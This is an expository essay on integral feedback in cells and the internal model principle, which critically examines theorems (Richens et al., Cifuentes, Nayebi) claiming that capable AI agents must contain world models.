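Biologists have also tried to put an integrator into a cell that lacks one. This is difficult because a molecule usually disappears faster when there is more of it, so its amount doesn't keep an exact running total. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* (2018) describes one solution, in which the output controls how fast the cell makes a molecule and an overloaded enzyme destroys it at a constant rate.

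Briat, Gupta and Khammash proposed another design in 2016, the *antithetic controller*. The cell makes one protein, x₁, at a constant rate r, and a second, x₂, at a rate equal to the output y. The two bind to each other and become inactive, and whatever x₁ is left over drives the output up:

dx₁/dt = r − ηx₁x₂

dx₂/dt = y − ηx₁x₂

Here η sets how readily the two proteins bind. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = r − y, so the difference between the amounts of the two proteins is an exact running total of the error. If the system settles, y equals r.

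Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built this controller in living *E. coli*. They noted that integral feedback had not been achieved in living cells before because the computation is complex. Bacteria already have a pair of proteins that bind in this way: a σ factor, which a cell needs to start reading a gene, and an anti-σ factor, which blocks the σ factor.

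In this controller too, the integrator is a combination of two concentrations rather than a single substance. But it passes the test that the feedforward circuit failed. If an experimenter holds y above r, x₂ is made faster than x₁, and x₁ − x₂ keeps falling. So needing a change of variables doesn't by itself show that an integrator exists only in the mathematics. That depends on whether the combined quantity responds to the output.

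Even this integrator leaks in a growing cell, because growth dilutes the cell's contents. Suppose the cell makes 100 copies of x₁ a minute, the difference between the proteins settles at 50 copies, and the cell doubles in size every half hour. Dilution then reduces the difference by about 1.2 copies a minute, and the output settles about 1.2% below its target.

### What the bacterium has copied

In steady conditions, M settles at a level that depends on the amount of attractant. Araujo and Liotta's *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) calls such a signal a "memory trace" of the conditions the system has met. M contains no information about where the attractant came from, or about its future level beyond the rule that it "stays the same". Sontag observed in 2003 that all the biological examples up to then involved constant inputs. He suggested that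 organisms' daily clocks might be internal models of day and night, which would be richer than M, but one would first have to show that something in the organism adapts perfectly to the daily cycle.

Such a simple internal model has an advantage for a bacterium looking for food. As the bacterium swims towards nutrients, the concentration around it keeps rising. An integrator can't fully cancel a steadily rising disturbance, so the receptors' activity stays below its resting value and the bacterium continues to tumble less often, which keeps it moving in the right direction. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (2006) therefore treats integral feedback as a way to measure how fast a signal is changing, with perfect adaptation as a consequence. In Barkai and Leibler's model, a change of less than 1% a second in the share of receptors bound to attractant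 is enough to make the cell drift up the gradient at around a micron a second.

A second integrator would let the cell also copy steadily rising signals. During a long, steady rise, its tumbling would then return to the resting rate, and the cell would lose its indication that it was heading towards food.

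## What the principle does not show about capable AI systems

*E. coli* finds food with an internal model that contains only the rule "stays the same". Writers on brains, robots and AI have drawn much larger conclusions from the same body of theory. They argue that a good regulator must contain a model of its environment, and that a capable AI system must therefore contain a world model, because it regulates its surroundings or at least steers them towards a goal.

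If the argument worked, we could settle whether large language models have world models by pointing to their good performance, without looking inside a network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as contested and cites Yann LeCun's view that systems that generate text piece by piece lack world models in principle.

### Who has drawn the inference

Thobani lists other works that cite the two theorems, besides those by Seligman and Atkeson. Piantadosi (2021) cites Conant and Ashby as showing that a controller must contain a model, in the sense of an isomorphism. The list also includes works in psychology and neuroscience by Moray, Seth, Barrett, and Graziano and colleagues, and a robotics paper by Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi.

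*Business World Model* (2026), an AI paper, defines a world model as something an agent uses to dry-run scenarios before it acts. It traces the idea to Conant and Ashby and to Francis and Wonham, and concludes that good control requires a predictive model that guides actions. But the sentence it quotes from Francis and Wonham mentions only disturbance and reference signals. The paper also cites model predictive control, in which the controller simulates the plant under various inputs and applies the best one. Such a controller does dry-run scenarios, but only because engineers chose that method. Francis and Wonham's theorem does not require simulation, since the controller u = 2e + ∫e satisfies it without simulating anything.

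*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the good regulator theorem to link control with internal models, but says that an organism may "embody" its model, which can be anything from an implicit feature of the body to a full world model. With "model" defined this broadly, we can't use the theorem to determine which kind an AI system has.

Some people go further and argue that a machine that regulates well has a model, and that having a model is enough for some form of experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature and nobody thinks it is conscious. The reply works, but the paper should not have granted that regulation always needs a model. An on-off thermostat regulates temperature well enough for most households, and neither theorem shows that it contains a model in any demanding sense.

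Other researchers cite the theorems but do not rely on them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls the good regulator theorem the classical statement of the idea that competent agents need a world model, then turns to newer results. Li and colleagues say that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and *General agents contain world models* says that the theorem shows only that an agent has a deterministic policy. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) includes both theorems among earlier results that rely on strong axioms, cover only specialised and exactly optimal regulation, or do not show that an agent needs a particular internal representation.

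### The hope for a selection theorem

The inference may fail as it stands but still point to a useful theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed looking for results on which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit, will favour in a broad class of environments.

Suppose a trader will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the apple. After each round the trader has the same apple and three pennies fewer. Coherence theorems show that, under certain conditions, any strategy that avoids such waste is equivalent to maximising expected utility. If competition eliminates wasteful traders, one can infer that the survivors' strategies have this property under the same conditions. Wentworth calls results that support such inferences selection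 theorems, and he lists the good regulator theorem and his own repair of it as further examples. He expects that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want.

The result he most wants concerns *agent-like structure*, meaning a world model together with a search process that uses it to choose actions. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) seeks to show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably has both. Nobody had proved this when the essay appeared, and the researcher Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for it. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* frames the same question as whether filtering for systems that behave like agents leaves us with systems built like agents. One difficulty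 is that an enormous lookup table, with the best action for every situation, would pass any test of behaviour.

Dovetail researchers examined in 2025 whether the internal model principle could serve as a selection theorem, and concluded that its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent. The principle looks promising because it lets us infer from a controller's success that the controller contains a model, and that model covers how the environment changes. *Distilling the internal model principle*, the first of two linked essays from the Dovetail fellowship, presents it as a possible selection theorem and introduces it with the example of a friendly AI that has to track a super-AI.

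### A pursuer that waits

An example in the second essay shows most of the difficulties. A hare and a hound are on a ring of twelve squares. The hare moves one square clockwise every turn. The hound moves one square clockwise if it shares a square with the hare, and otherwise stays put. Within eleven turns the hare reaches the hound's square, and after that they move together.

If the target is for the hound and the hare to share a square, this hound meets all of Wonham's conditions. The system reaches the target from any starting point, and from then on the hound's next square depends only on its present one. The hound therefore contains a faithful model of the hare, although it never chases anything.

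The model covers only the target states. Before the hound and hare meet, the hound's square is unrelated to the hare's. The same limitation applies to the heated room. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the running total has settled at 4, and someone briefly opens a window and cools the room to 18 °C. As the room recovers, the total rises to about 5.2 before it falls back to 4. In a settled room, a total of 5.2 would correspond to an outdoor temperature of −6 °C. The total is therefore a misleading guide to the outdoor temperature while the controller is correcting the room's temperature.

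The theorem also has no bearing on how well a controller gets from bad states to good ones. A hound that walked anticlockwise to meet the hare, and stopped for it at the last step, would need at most six turns instead of eleven. It would have the same internal model as the hound that waits, because the two behave differently only before they reach the hare. For most AI systems, the whole task is to reach a good state. A chess program has to turn an even position into a won one, and a rescue robot reaches a good state only once it has found someone. Success in the theorem is also all or nothing, so the theorem can't rank one delivery plan above another that uses 10% more fuel.

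The proof of the principle assumes that a regulator doesn't respond to its surroundings while it is on target. A self-driving car doesn't meet this condition, because it still steers by its cameras when it is in the middle of its lane. The condition matters much less for control than responding when off target, which a regulator must do to correct errors.

Randomness in the hare's moves would break the match, as random shift changes did for the factory sign. The theorem is arguably about regulation after a system has settled down, when many systems are nearly deterministic. That makes it reasonable to ignore randomness in a heated house, but a backgammon program faces new dice at every turn. Conant and Ashby's theorem and Wentworth's repair allow random environments, but the models they guarantee need not include how the environment changes. The Dovetail researchers want to combine the two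 approaches.

Finally, an environment, as Baltieri and colleagues define it, does not react to the controller. The hare fits this definition because it ignores the hound, but it would not if it bolted when it saw the hound. The definition also excludes a chess opponent and a market that reacts to a trading program's orders. One could count these as part of the plant, but the theorem doesn't require a model of the plant. The theorem's definition of a model also doesn't require the controller to influence anything, so a rock on a beach can meet it.

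### Signals and consequences

Even if the theorem covered noisy environments, approximate success and the approach to the target, its internal model would still be the wrong kind for a planner. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains that agents use world models to anticipate the consequences of the actions they are considering. The theorem's internal model maps each state of the environment to the next and does not take an action as input. The hound contains the rule "one square clockwise", but nothing in it represents what would happen if it stepped the other way.

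The psychologist Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that after learning a maze, rats could take shortcuts they had never walked. To choose a shortcut deliberately, a rat has to know roughly where an untried turn leads. The maze doesn't move, so in the theorem's terms there is hardly any outside signal to copy. Almost everything the rat needs to know is about the plant, meaning where its own movements will take it.

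The robustness requirement further weakens the inference from the principle to capable AI systems. This requirement forces a linear controller to copy the disturbance, but it also means that the controller works in many different rooms without exact knowledge of any of them. A planner that relies on simulating its room could choose badly if it simulated the wrong one.

### What the principle does support

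The principle still proves that, in some cases, a system can perform as it does only if it has a particular internal structure. The argument about the sealed box on the wall also applies to a trained network. Suppose a network receives only a delivery drone's height error and holds the drone at exactly the right height with parcels of different weights. The network must then have some internal state that stores a value, so anyone who inspects the network knows to look for that state.

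The guarantee is less secure for more complicated signals, because neural networks are nonlinear. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2023) note that an internal model is necessary and sufficient for robust regulation in linear systems, but that fully extending this result to general nonlinear systems is still an open problem.

The linear theorem also suggests that the copy a controller needs grows with the complexity of the disturbances it must cancel. A room controller needs one stored number to cancel constant weather, but seven to cancel constant weather plus swings with periods of 24, 12 and 8 hours. By extrapolation, a system that exactly cancelled every possible disturbance would need a copy of whatever generates them.

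Even a rich copy can be very unlike an understanding of the world. For example, a controller that sets a heater once an hour might have to cancel any disturbance that repeats every week, whatever its shape. The generator of all such signals has 168 states, one for each hour of the week. The simplest copy of this generator is a recording of the heater power needed over the past week, which the controller plays back and corrects. If heat came from a bakery next door, the recording would fit it perfectly, including the Sunday closing, but would not help predict what happens if the bakery moves away.

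The principle also requires a rich copy only if the controller must cancel disturbances exactly. People judge AI systems by test scores, profits or finished tasks, and almost never require zero error. When small errors are acceptable, a much simpler copy may be enough. For example, the integrator alone kept the room within a quarter of a degree despite the daily swing.

### A principle for robots

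*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) tries to go further by including actions in the model from the start. It describes a robot that sends motor commands and receives sensor readings. Each command takes each state of the robot's environment to a definite next state. The paper calls the robot *surpriseless* if its internal state always determines its sensor reading, so that no two sequences of commands lead to the same internal state but different readings.

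This condition alone is easy to meet. A robot that logged every command would be surpriseless in any environment, because no two sequences would leave the same log. The aim is therefore to find the smallest internal structure that meets the condition. The construction groups all possible command sequences by their final reading. It then splits the groups, only as far as necessary, until a group and the next command always determine the next group. The paper calls this property *sufficiency*.

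A corridor with four positions shows how the splitting works. The robot can go left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows green at the left end and white everywhere else, so at first the three white positions are in one group. But a step left from the second position produces green, while a step left from the third or fourth doesn't, so the second position gets its own group. The third and fourth positions can now be separated too, because a step left from the third leads to the second, while a step left from the fourth leads to the third. The robot ends up with four internal states that are connected exactly as the four positions are.

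Weinstein and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one reading occurs in only one state and no command takes two different states to the same state. One of their examples is an arm with three joints that turn in steps of one degree. It senses only a click in one position. If every joint can turn all the way round, the arm has up to 46.7 million positions. An arm that achieved sufficiency with the smallest possible structure would still contain a copy of them all, including which movements obstacles block.

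Unlike the hound's copy, this one covers every state and gives the result of every command, but only under strong assumptions. The world must be discrete and deterministic, and the robot must be able to get from any state to any other. The internal structure must be ready for every possible sequence of commands, whatever the sensors report. The construction also works on an infinite tree of sequences, so no robot could carry it out as described. The paper calls the sufficiency assumption unrealistic and the resulting match too strong for most applications. It suggests that later work should look at surprise only where it affects the agent's goals.

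A further limitation, and a more important one for the inference about AI, is that the theorem starts from perfect prediction, while the inference starts from good performance. A robot whose only job is to reach the green end of the corridor can always succeed by going left at every step, which requires no memory.

The result would be different if someone could send the robot to any of the four positions. To reach the third, it could go left until it saw green and then right twice, but it would have to keep count and know where the steps led. The Dovetail fellowship has since moved towards arguments from many goals. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a January 2026 talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending *General agents contain world models* to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their world.

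## Proofs that agents with many goals encode their environment

The robot in the corridor needs to know where its steps lead only if its owner may send it to many different positions. Since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems based on this observation. As in the internal model principle, good performance implies a model, but these theorems don't require error feedback, zero error, or surroundings that the agent can't affect. In these papers, "environment" means everything outside the agent, including the plant.

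Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes in conditions must have learned a causal model, which describes what causes what. Suppose a hotel's night porter hears that an electrician is testing the fire alarm, and he stays at his desk when it rings. On another night he hears that the alarm is disconnected and there is smoke in the kitchen, and he wakes the guests. Both decisions suggest he knows that fires set off alarms and that alarms don't start fires. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the proof takes the agent's preferences as given and recovers the causal model from its decisions. This method needs unlimited exact answers about how the agent would act, and nobody has yet worked out how many ordinary observations would be enough.

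Richens, Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind then kept the conditions fixed and varied the goals. Their paper, *General agents contain world models*, is now the usual source for the claim that capable AI systems must have world models.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. For every state and action, a table gives the probability of each possible next state. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximate copy of this table, so it includes the effects of actions, unlike the model in the internal model principle. They assume that the agent always sees the current state, that the table never changes, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes environments where some changes can't be undone, such as one where a robot can fall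 down a staircase but not climb back up.

A simple goal is to bring about a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence with a fixed order, and a larger goal can be to complete any one of several such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the two rooms in the opposite order before returning. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, which is three for this robot.

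The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a fixed rule that returns one action for each goal and history so far. It can be suboptimal, but it must satisfy a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

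### Ten pushes at a door

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a heavy door, and a push gets it through 70% of the time. An outsider who has never seen the door, and can't look inside the robot, wants to know that percentage. The outsider tells the robot to achieve either of two goals:

- Beep, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times.
- Flash a light, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

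After each push, the robot returns to its starting place in front of the door. It can't affect how often a push works, so it does best by picking the likelier goal. Its first action reveals which goal it picked. The outsider asks the question for k = 0, then k = 1, and so on.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | flash |
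| 6 | 35% | 65% | flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | beep |

The robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7, so the outsider divides 7 by 10 and estimates a 70% chance that the door lets the robot through. This estimate is exactly right only by luck, because any chance between about 65% and 74% would produce the same switch. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to 69.4% to 70.4%.

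The outsider uses only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to push the door. The outsider recovers the whole table by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but only where the two goals are about equally likely. Suppose δ is 0.2, so the robot must do at least 80% as well as the best agent. At k = 6, the wrong goal has a 35% chance of success and the right one 65%, so the wrong goal is only 54% as good and the robot still has to flash. It has to beep at k = 7 for the same reason. If δ is 0.5, it may choose either goal at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the outsider's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

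### How accurate the recovered model is

If p is the true probability and p̂ the outsider's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push adds two subgoals, one for the attempt and one for its outcome, and the beep or flash adds one more. For the door, the estimate from a perfect agent is off by at most 0.046 when the goals involve 100 pushes. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent if the goals involve 1,000 pushes. Any failure rate below 1 therefore allows an arbitrarily accurate estimate if the goals are long enough.

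The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. Over ten attempts, the best agent bets on "no successes" for any outcome with a chance below about 6.7%. The outsider then can't distinguish a chance of one in twenty from one in a million, and the agent doesn't need to. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents with limited goals may need only a sparse model of the common transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone using the model to check a plan's safety, because the rare outcome may be the dangerous one.

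The goals are also odd. As stated, the theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth n, so it wouldn't apply to a robot that delivers every parcel on time but bets very badly on how often it will get through a door in 100 pushes. The proof uses only a small subset of these goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would work too. Each question in the proof is still complicated. The choice at k = 7, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures in ten pushes.

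*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses only two sequences per question. The robot chooses between getting through the door r times in a row and failing s times in a row. At a door that works 70% of the time, three successes in a row have a 34% chance, four in a row have a 24% chance, and a single failure has a 30% chance. So a perfect robot prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices show that the door's true chance of working is between about 68% and 72%. In this version the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the general bound above.

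### Immediate goals, and the thermostat

Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing similar holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which must be reached with the first action. Suppose the robot can push the door or kick it, and has to get through with one action. If it pushes, the outsider learns that pushing works at least as often as kicking. But both might always work, or neither might ever work, so the outsider can't put any limit on either probability. The proof relies on cases like these, in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal. Such an agent may still need to know which action is better, but it doesn't need a table of probabilities.

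The outsider can learn even less from a thermostat. Its owner can turn the dial from 18 °C to 22 °C, but can't set it to pursue whichever of the two it is more likely to reach. The thermostat never chooses between goals, so the algorithm can't extract anything from it. The same is true of the heated room's controller, u = 2e + ∫e, even though the internal model principle shows that it contains a copy of the rule that the weather stays constant.

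An agent with a single goal can still reveal something about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much for a policy that is optimal for one reward. For a thermostat, the amount is small. Suppose you know that the thermostat works, but not whether the machine it controls heats or cools the room. If the thermostat turns the machine on when the room is cold, the machine must be a heater. If both possibilities seemed equally likely at first, you have learned one bit.

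### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned about it by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length of training. The algorithm then offered the agents choices between runs of successes and runs of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

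| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduce the error only up to a point. The remaining error is probably in what the agents had learned, which the algorithm seems to have recovered along with its mistakes. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error in the last row.

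The agents also violated the theorem's main condition. They failed completely at some goals no matter how long they trained, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound was uninformative. The average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 4%.

The experiment is weaker evidence that capable agents develop models. Richens and colleagues designed each agent to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it. They showed that an outsider can read out a model known to be there, at least in a small environment. They did not test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

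### Agents that toss coins or can't see

Cifuentes drops the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and always sees the current state.

If an agent acts partly at random, its choices may not reveal what it knows. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing, and then carries out the goal as well as possible. It succeeds half the time for every k. Even the best agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5, although its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and proves that the choices of every such agent still reveal the probabilities. For 100 pushes and δ = 0.2, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.08 of the truth, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

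The result for agents with limited sight holds even if the agent sees nothing. If the delivery robot is blindfolded, it can beep or flash and then move at random for as long as necessary. Eventually it will have pushed the door ten times by chance. Since there is no time limit, no agent could do better. The robot's only intelligent decision is whether to beep or flash, for which it has to know how often a push works, but it never has to know where it is. Cifuentes notes that such an agent may achieve its goal without realising it.

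The result depends on the goals being defined by the true state of the environment. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. The extension is mathematically sound, but it supports the claim about real AI agents less than its title suggests, because people usually judge such agents by results they can observe and care how long the work takes.

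### Bets that require memory

Nayebi assumes that the agent has low average regret over a range of tasks, a condition that researchers could measure more easily. The agent may act at random, and it may fail badly at some tasks. The proofs reduce each task to a bet with two options.

If an event has a 70% chance, an agent that always bets on it wins 70% of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way one time in ten wins 66% of the time, a relative loss, or regret, of about 6%. If the regret on such bets is only 1%, the agent bets the wrong way at most 1.75% of the time. For an event with a 51% chance, an agent with the same regret could bet the wrong way about a quarter of the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but shows little about events that are close to a coin toss.

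When the agent sees the whole state, Nayebi uses goals like the ones with the door and recovers the table of probabilities with a small average error. The other assumptions are much the same as in the original theorem. But part of Nayebi's error bound depends only on the average regret, so longer goals don't reduce it. This follows from the weaker condition, under which an agent could know almost every door in the building, be completely wrong about one, and still have low average regret.

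The recovered table doesn't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example equivalent to the following one. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and each lights it half the time. In one design, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button the robot presses. In another, the toss decides which button works. If the robot presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right one would also have worked in the first design but not in the second. The probabilities for each button are the same in both designs, so the table doesn't distinguish them.

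For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi replaces the goals with predictions. A questioner names a series of actions and an event, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen if those actions are taken. The questions must include enough events with probabilities far from one half, some above and some below, because otherwise an agent could do well by giving the same answer every time.

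To find an event's probability, the questioner lets the agent bet on either the event or a lottery, and varies the lottery's chance of winning. The agent switches to the lottery when it becomes the better bet. Yes-or-no bets don't reveal the probability, since a perfect agent bets on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the estimates have a typical error of at most 5 percentage points. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 15 points.

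Nayebi's theorem on memory concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation. For example, on two evenings the delivery robot faces the same closed door. On one evening it saw the porter lock the door an hour earlier, so a push has a 10% chance of working, and on the other the chance is 90%. If the robot's memory is in the same state both times, it has to bet the same way on whether a push will work, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random. Its regret then averages at least 44% over the two evenings. An agent with low regret on many such questions must therefore keep the important histories apart in its memory. Nayebi calls such memory belief-like, because it keeps the differences in the past that matter for predicting the future.

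Unlike Wentworth's theorem about what a regulator has to store, this one doesn't require perfect decisions or the smallest possible memory, but it also doesn't specify what form the memory takes. A robot that kept a full video of its past could satisfy it without storing any probabilities. Nayebi shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same questions and keep only the distinctions those questions require, their memories are the same up to a relabelling.

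Nayebi also applies the theorem to tasks from several regimes. If the same question has opposite answers in two regimes, a competent agent must track which regime it is in. Nayebi compares such long-lasting internal variables to basic elements of emotion. They would influence behaviour across many tasks, as moods do, but the proof does not show that the agent feels anything, and Nayebi does not claim that it does.

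### Does the agent use the model?

An agent need not use a model that can be recovered from it. Someone who watched a commuter leave home every morning could work out part of the railway timetable, even if the commuter had never seen the timetable and just left when the radio news ended. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. *Math for AI safety* points out that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether and how the model is represented inside the agent.

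Richens and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the *activations* of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a particular input. They determine the network's choices, and the choices determine the world model, so the activations must determine the world model too.

I think this is right about the activations for all the questions together, but not about those for any single question. When the network is given the choice at k = 7, its activations only have to lead to a beep. The number 0.7 doesn't have to appear in them, or in the activations for any other value of k. The network's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same from one question to the next. The proof requires the weights to produce good enough answers for every k, but not in any particular way.

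The robot could carry a card that reads "flash up to 6, beep from 7". The outsider would extract 0.7 from it, because whoever wrote the card knew how the door behaves. But the robot couldn't use the card to work out how long a delivery is likely to take, so the card fails the test of use that separates an integrator from a rock on a beach. The card also can't run offline as a simulation of the door.

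Nobody could write such cards for every goal because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent of limited size that handles a large share of these goals probably computes its answers from something the goals have in common, and the table of probabilities is the obvious candidate. This is the best reason to expect a competent agent to use its model, but it depends on the agent's size being limited, which the theorem doesn't assume.

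The outsider has less freedom than the observer who describes a thermostat as having beliefs. The algorithm returns one set of numbers, which must be close to the truth if the agent is competent. But someone has to establish that competence separately. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent doesn't meet the regret bound in the real environment, some model that differs from that environment makes the same behaviour look competent. For example, a robot that wrongly believes the door works half the time would switch at k = 5, and an outsider who assumed the robot was competent would conclude that the door works half the time. Richens and colleagues suggest that the same algorithm can be used to recover an agent's own model, whether or not it is true, if one assumes only that the agent acts consistently with that model.

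### What researchers find in trained networks

To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. They usually train a simpler program, called a *probe*, to read a feature of the environment from the network's activations. They then change the activations to represent a different situation and check whether the network acts as if that situation were real. Richens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and others that recovered the positions on a game board from a network's activations. They also cite Bush and others (2025) as evidence that agents trained without an explicit model may develop a form of planning.

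Such studies directly test whether an agent uses a model, which the theorems don't. They can also find knowledge that an agent has but fails to act on, perhaps because it plans badly. But Richens and colleagues point out three weaknesses. A probe learns from examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. Many probes recover only the present state, not what a move will lead to. Finally, requiring the network to respond sensibly to altered activations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

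The network's knowledge might also be a patchwork of rules that each work in some situations but don't fit together. The original theorem limits this, because a large gap in an agent's knowledge of common transitions would make it fail at some goal and so violate the regret bound. An agent that only has low average regret can have such gaps. Real systems are more likely to be of this kind, since every group of agents in the experiment failed completely at some goals, even though the environment had only 20 states.

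Training results give indirect evidence that language models have gaps of this sort. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained language models to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, such as what a terminal prints after a command. They used more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains, including web browsers and Android phones. A model that received this training before it was trained as an agent did better on seven agent benchmarks. If the model could already predict these environments as well as it needed to, the extra training should have made little difference. The improvement could also have other causes, because, as the Qwen team notes, predicting terminal output exercises reasoning and the handling of long texts.

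### Where later papers go too far

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem in its introduction as proof that any agent that generalises across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. It leaves out the theorem's conditions that the agent sees the whole state and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the paper's environments, because a phone screen shows only a small part of the phone's state and web pages change from day to day. The extensions by Cifuentes and Nayebi come closer to covering these environments, but they have their own conditions.

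The loose use of "world model" makes such overstatements easy. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model of the world. The theorem concerns this implicit kind of model, so a reader who pictures a simulator inside the agent will think it proves much more than it does.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, meaning that any training method that produces a general agent also produces an implicit model. They add that this removes a key motivation for model-free training, in which nobody builds a separate model for the agent. That second claim goes beyond the proof, because the theorem doesn't compare the efficiency of training methods. Model-free training might still be the most efficient way to get both the agent and its implicit model.

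*Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites the theorem for the idea that an agent able to predict the results of its actions can in principle do no worse than one that can't. The idea is reasonable if the agent can ignore its predictions, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't compare agents that can predict with agents that can't. In practice, bad predictions can do harm. A robot that wrongly expects the door to stay shut will take the long way round, and may arrive later than one that predicts nothing and simply pushes.
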